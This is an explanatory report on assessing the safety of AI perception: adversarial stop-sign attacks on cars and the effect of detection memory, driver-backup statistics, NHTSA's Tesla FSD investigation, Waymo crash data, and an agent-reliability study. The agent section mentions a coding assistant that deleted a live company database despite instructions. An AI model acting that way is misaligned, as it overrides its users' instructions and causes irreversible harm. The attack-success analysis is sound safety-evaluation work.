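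This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. A false sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign on its approach, and the attack succeeds at each with probability 0.9. The chance of hiding a real sign throughout is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

while the chance that a false sign appears at least once is

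1 − 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 99.99999999%

Even an attack that succeeds in only 10% of its attempts makes a false sign appear 65% of the time. It hides a real sign in about one in ten billion approaches.

The result depends on how many chances there are and whether they are independent. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers the last 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, so it gets ten chances only if it can store a sign in 0.22 seconds. The experiments showed only that one second is enough. If the car needs the full second, it has about two chances, and hiding works about 80% of the time. The chances are also correlated, as errors in consecutive frames usually are. With perfect correlation, both kinds of attack would succeed 90% of the time.

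Wang and colleagues applied a similar formula to success rates they had measured at different distances for an attacker who knows the network. RP₂ hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres, and its estimated success against a car with memory was 6.6%. Frame by frame, SIB was about three times as good at hiding a sign as at making a false one appear. With memory included, however, its estimated success was higher for false signs (87.6%) than for hiding (45.1%). The researchers did not test false signs on the four cars.

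Memory also does not explain all the results on the cars. The attacks fooled only one car, which has memory, while the only car without memory resisted all six patterns. The researchers call memory only one possible major factor. Differences between the cars' networks and the public detectors probably matter too.

Storing detections can cause trouble without any attacker. If the network wrongly sees a stop sign in one frame in 1,000, a car that checks ten frames per approach and stores any detection will have a false sign on about 1% of approaches. For the pedestrian detector, a rule that brakes after a single detection would likewise reduce misses but multiply false alarms. To predict how often the car will miss a pedestrian or brake falsely, the assessor needs both the error rate per frame and the rule for when detections trigger braking.

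### The driver as a backup

In driver assistance the last backup is a person. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that testing an AI system alone misjudges how safe it is when people also check for hazards. If a person notices 80% of hazards and the AI 70%, and their mistakes are independent, both miss only

0.2 × 0.3 = 6%

An AI that scores only 70% on a test thus cuts missed hazards from 20% to 6%. The example is about laboratory safety, but the same calculation applies to a driver and a camera.

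As with the camera and the radar, the weak point is the assumption that the driver and the system fail independently. People pay less attention when a system usually works, and they may be least alert when it fails. If the driver notices only a quarter of the hazards that the system misses, together they miss 0.3 × 0.75, or 22.5%, of all hazards, which is worse than an attentive driver alone. Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous case is when people defer uncritically to a wrong answer.

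### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

US regulators are investigating crashes in which the driver may have been a poor backup. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes using only cameras, and the driver must stay ready to take over. In October 2024, after reports of four crashes, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating how FSD behaves in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

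In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to recognise that glare or airborne particles had degraded the camera's view, or gave no warning until just before impact. In further crashes found during the review, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes as the step that typically precedes a recall. The investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

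Benchmarks for fog and brightness would have pointed to this weakness, but they score the network's outputs, whereas the alleged defect is that the system fails to detect when the camera has lost visibility and to warn the driver in time. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA raises the possibility that drivers did not know the system had reached its limits. The agency asks how far the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to alert the driver.

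We cannot calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes because nobody outside the company knows how many miles the cars drove in such conditions. In its letter, NHTSA asks for mileage by month and driving mode, but filling in the table of rain, low sun and clear skies would require mileage by weather. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA about gaps in its data and labelling, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

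Other records have similar gaps. Reuters' *US opens probe into fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that the agency has opened more than three dozen special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes where it suspected driver assistance was in use, with 20 deaths reported. Suspected use does not establish that the system caused the crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds three fatal crashes from federal filings, but the public versions of those filings are redacted.

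In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). A detector's false alarms that look bad in a test may do little harm on the road.

### Driverless fleets

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage and its crashes. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area. Waymo compares its crash record with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

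| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Implied human total | Implied Waymo total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

The last two columns follow from the published reductions. A count of three is small, and could plausibly have arisen by chance from a true average anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8. If the human benchmark is right, the reduction in serious crashes is therefore between 85% and 99%.

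The networks in these cars surely make mistakes in individual frames, as all known networks do. The crash record shows that the rest of the system, which includes lidar and radar, prevents most of these mistakes from doing harm. An estimate of harm based only on the networks' benchmark errors would have been far too high.

The record is limited as evidence. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the human total is an estimate. The comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets, and the five areas get little snow, so it provides little evidence about motorways or driving in snow. The software also changed over the years, so the record covers several versions of the system.

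The record is also too short to show compliance with the targets set for hardware. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 270 million miles take 13.5 million hours. Even with no serious crashes in that time, the upper bound on the serious-crash rate would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 20 times the level D limit.

### A scan reader in another hospital

Medical networks can lose accuracy when they are used at a different hospital. For *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC (0.5 for random guessing) was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

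Part of the reason was a shortcut based on where each X-ray was taken. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a network could identify an X-ray's institution more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by institution alone would have given an AUC of about 0.86, but it cannot distinguish between patients at the same hospital.

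This was a test on stored X-rays, so it does not show that any patient was harmed. A doctor who reads the same scan may catch some of the network's mistakes. But the error came from the data and would not have appeared in any test with added noise, attacks or bit flips. A hospital considering such a network should first test it on the hospital's own recent scans, with diagnoses that doctors made independently.

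### Has an attack or a bit flip caused an accident?

No publicly documented accident appears to have been traced to an adversarial input, a poisoned data set or a flipped bit in a neural network. Radiation has, however, been considered as a possible cause of incidents involving conventional electronics. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 suddenly lost height, injuring several people on board. Airbus later said that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls need, and about 6,000 aircraft needed software or hardware changes. After a Qantas A330 pitched down violently in 2008, Australian investigators traced the accident to false data from one computer. They considered whether a particle strike had triggered the fault but did not have enough evidence to decide.

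Aircraft carry detailed recorders, and investigators may spend years on a single accident. Car accidents get much less attention, and a fault in a network leaves few traces. A flipped activation is gone by the next image, and a flipped weight disappears when the car reloads its software. Somebody can peel a misleading sticker off a sign. A backdoor does nothing unusual until its trigger appears again. In each case the log shows a missed pedestrian, just as it would after an ordinary mistake.

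Such accidents could also be too rare to notice. The 10 FIT limit allows a fleet of a million cars only about 95 dangerous hardware failures over its working life. Some of those will cause no crash, and investigators would have to pick out the rest from many thousands of ordinary collisions.

The carmaker can make the causes easier to separate by saving the raw images and a fingerprint of the weights. Engineers can then run the same images through a clean copy of the network on a healthy chip. If the copy detects the pedestrian, they should suspect the hardware or altered weights. If it also misses the pedestrian, the cause is in the image or the training, and they can cover parts of the picture to see whether a sticker or a trigger was responsible. Storage is not a major obstacle, since one high-definition colour camera at 30 frames a second produces about 2.8 gigabytes in 15 seconds.

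Without such records, a finding of "no evidence" is hard to interpret. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency found no evidence that an alleged electronics flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed. That finding is a reason to doubt this explanation for those incidents, but it cannot show how often other kinds of hardware faults go unnoticed.

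### Reliability of AI agents

AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks with software tools, have shown a similar gap between test scores and performance in use. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton cite an incident in which a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. They propose twelve measures in four groups: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how often and how badly it breaks rules.

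Repeated runs reveal something that a single accuracy figure hides. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Suppose one agent always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the others, while another solves every task four times in five. Both are 80% accurate. The consistency of the former is 1, and that of the latter is

(2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36

A user can learn which tasks to give to the consistent agent. With the other, every task is a gamble.

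The researchers tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, then again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate faults in the tools. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier work had found errors in 24. Removing those tasks made the agents' confidence match their results better, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident.

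Over 24 months of releases, the agents' accuracy rose substantially, but their overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the request was rephrased.

The newest models tested, which include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on average break fewer rules and judge their own chances of success better than earlier models. But they are not reliably more consistent, and on GAIA some are worse at telling their successes from their failures. Stronger models have come out since the study, so its results may already understate what the best agents can do.

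The study excludes attacks, so a high score doesn't show how an agent behaves when somebody is trying to mislead it. It also used only one software setup per benchmark, and a language model judged the rule violations. The overall score leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare but severe harm. The main lesson for the developer of a pedestrian detector is to measure the other properties again for each new version, because accuracy can improve while they stay the same.

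### Exaggerated danger or untested safety?

This evidence can be read as showing that attack research exaggerates the danger. Published attacks mostly failed on commercial cars, and even the successful ones have simpler alternatives. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove the sign, which also works when a person is driving. Driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles with few serious crashes, and the failures that regulators are investigating involve glare and dust.

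Field records can also be read the opposite way, as too short and too free of attackers to reassure anyone. If nobody put up an altered sign along Waymo's routes, its record would be the same whether such signs fooled the cars every time or never. The record also cannot show what would happen once somebody published a pattern that worked on a popular model. Others could copy the pattern for the price of a poster, and unlike a missing stop sign, it might look harmless to passers-by.

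The evidence favours sceptics of attack research on how much harm attacks do today, and it gives good reason not to use an attack score as an accident rate. But it does not support ignoring attacks. In one car in four, two patterns defeated the stop-sign function in every run, and the people who found the patterns had no inside knowledge of the car.

Field records are the better evidence of how the pedestrian detector handles fog, glare and ordinary traffic, provided they include the mileage driven in each condition. Resistance to attack has to be tested on the finished car, with its memory, radar and braking rules in place. Those tests should include attempts to make the car detect pedestrians who aren't there, as well as attempts to hide real ones, since a system that brakes on a single detection is likely to be easiest to fool with a false pedestrian.
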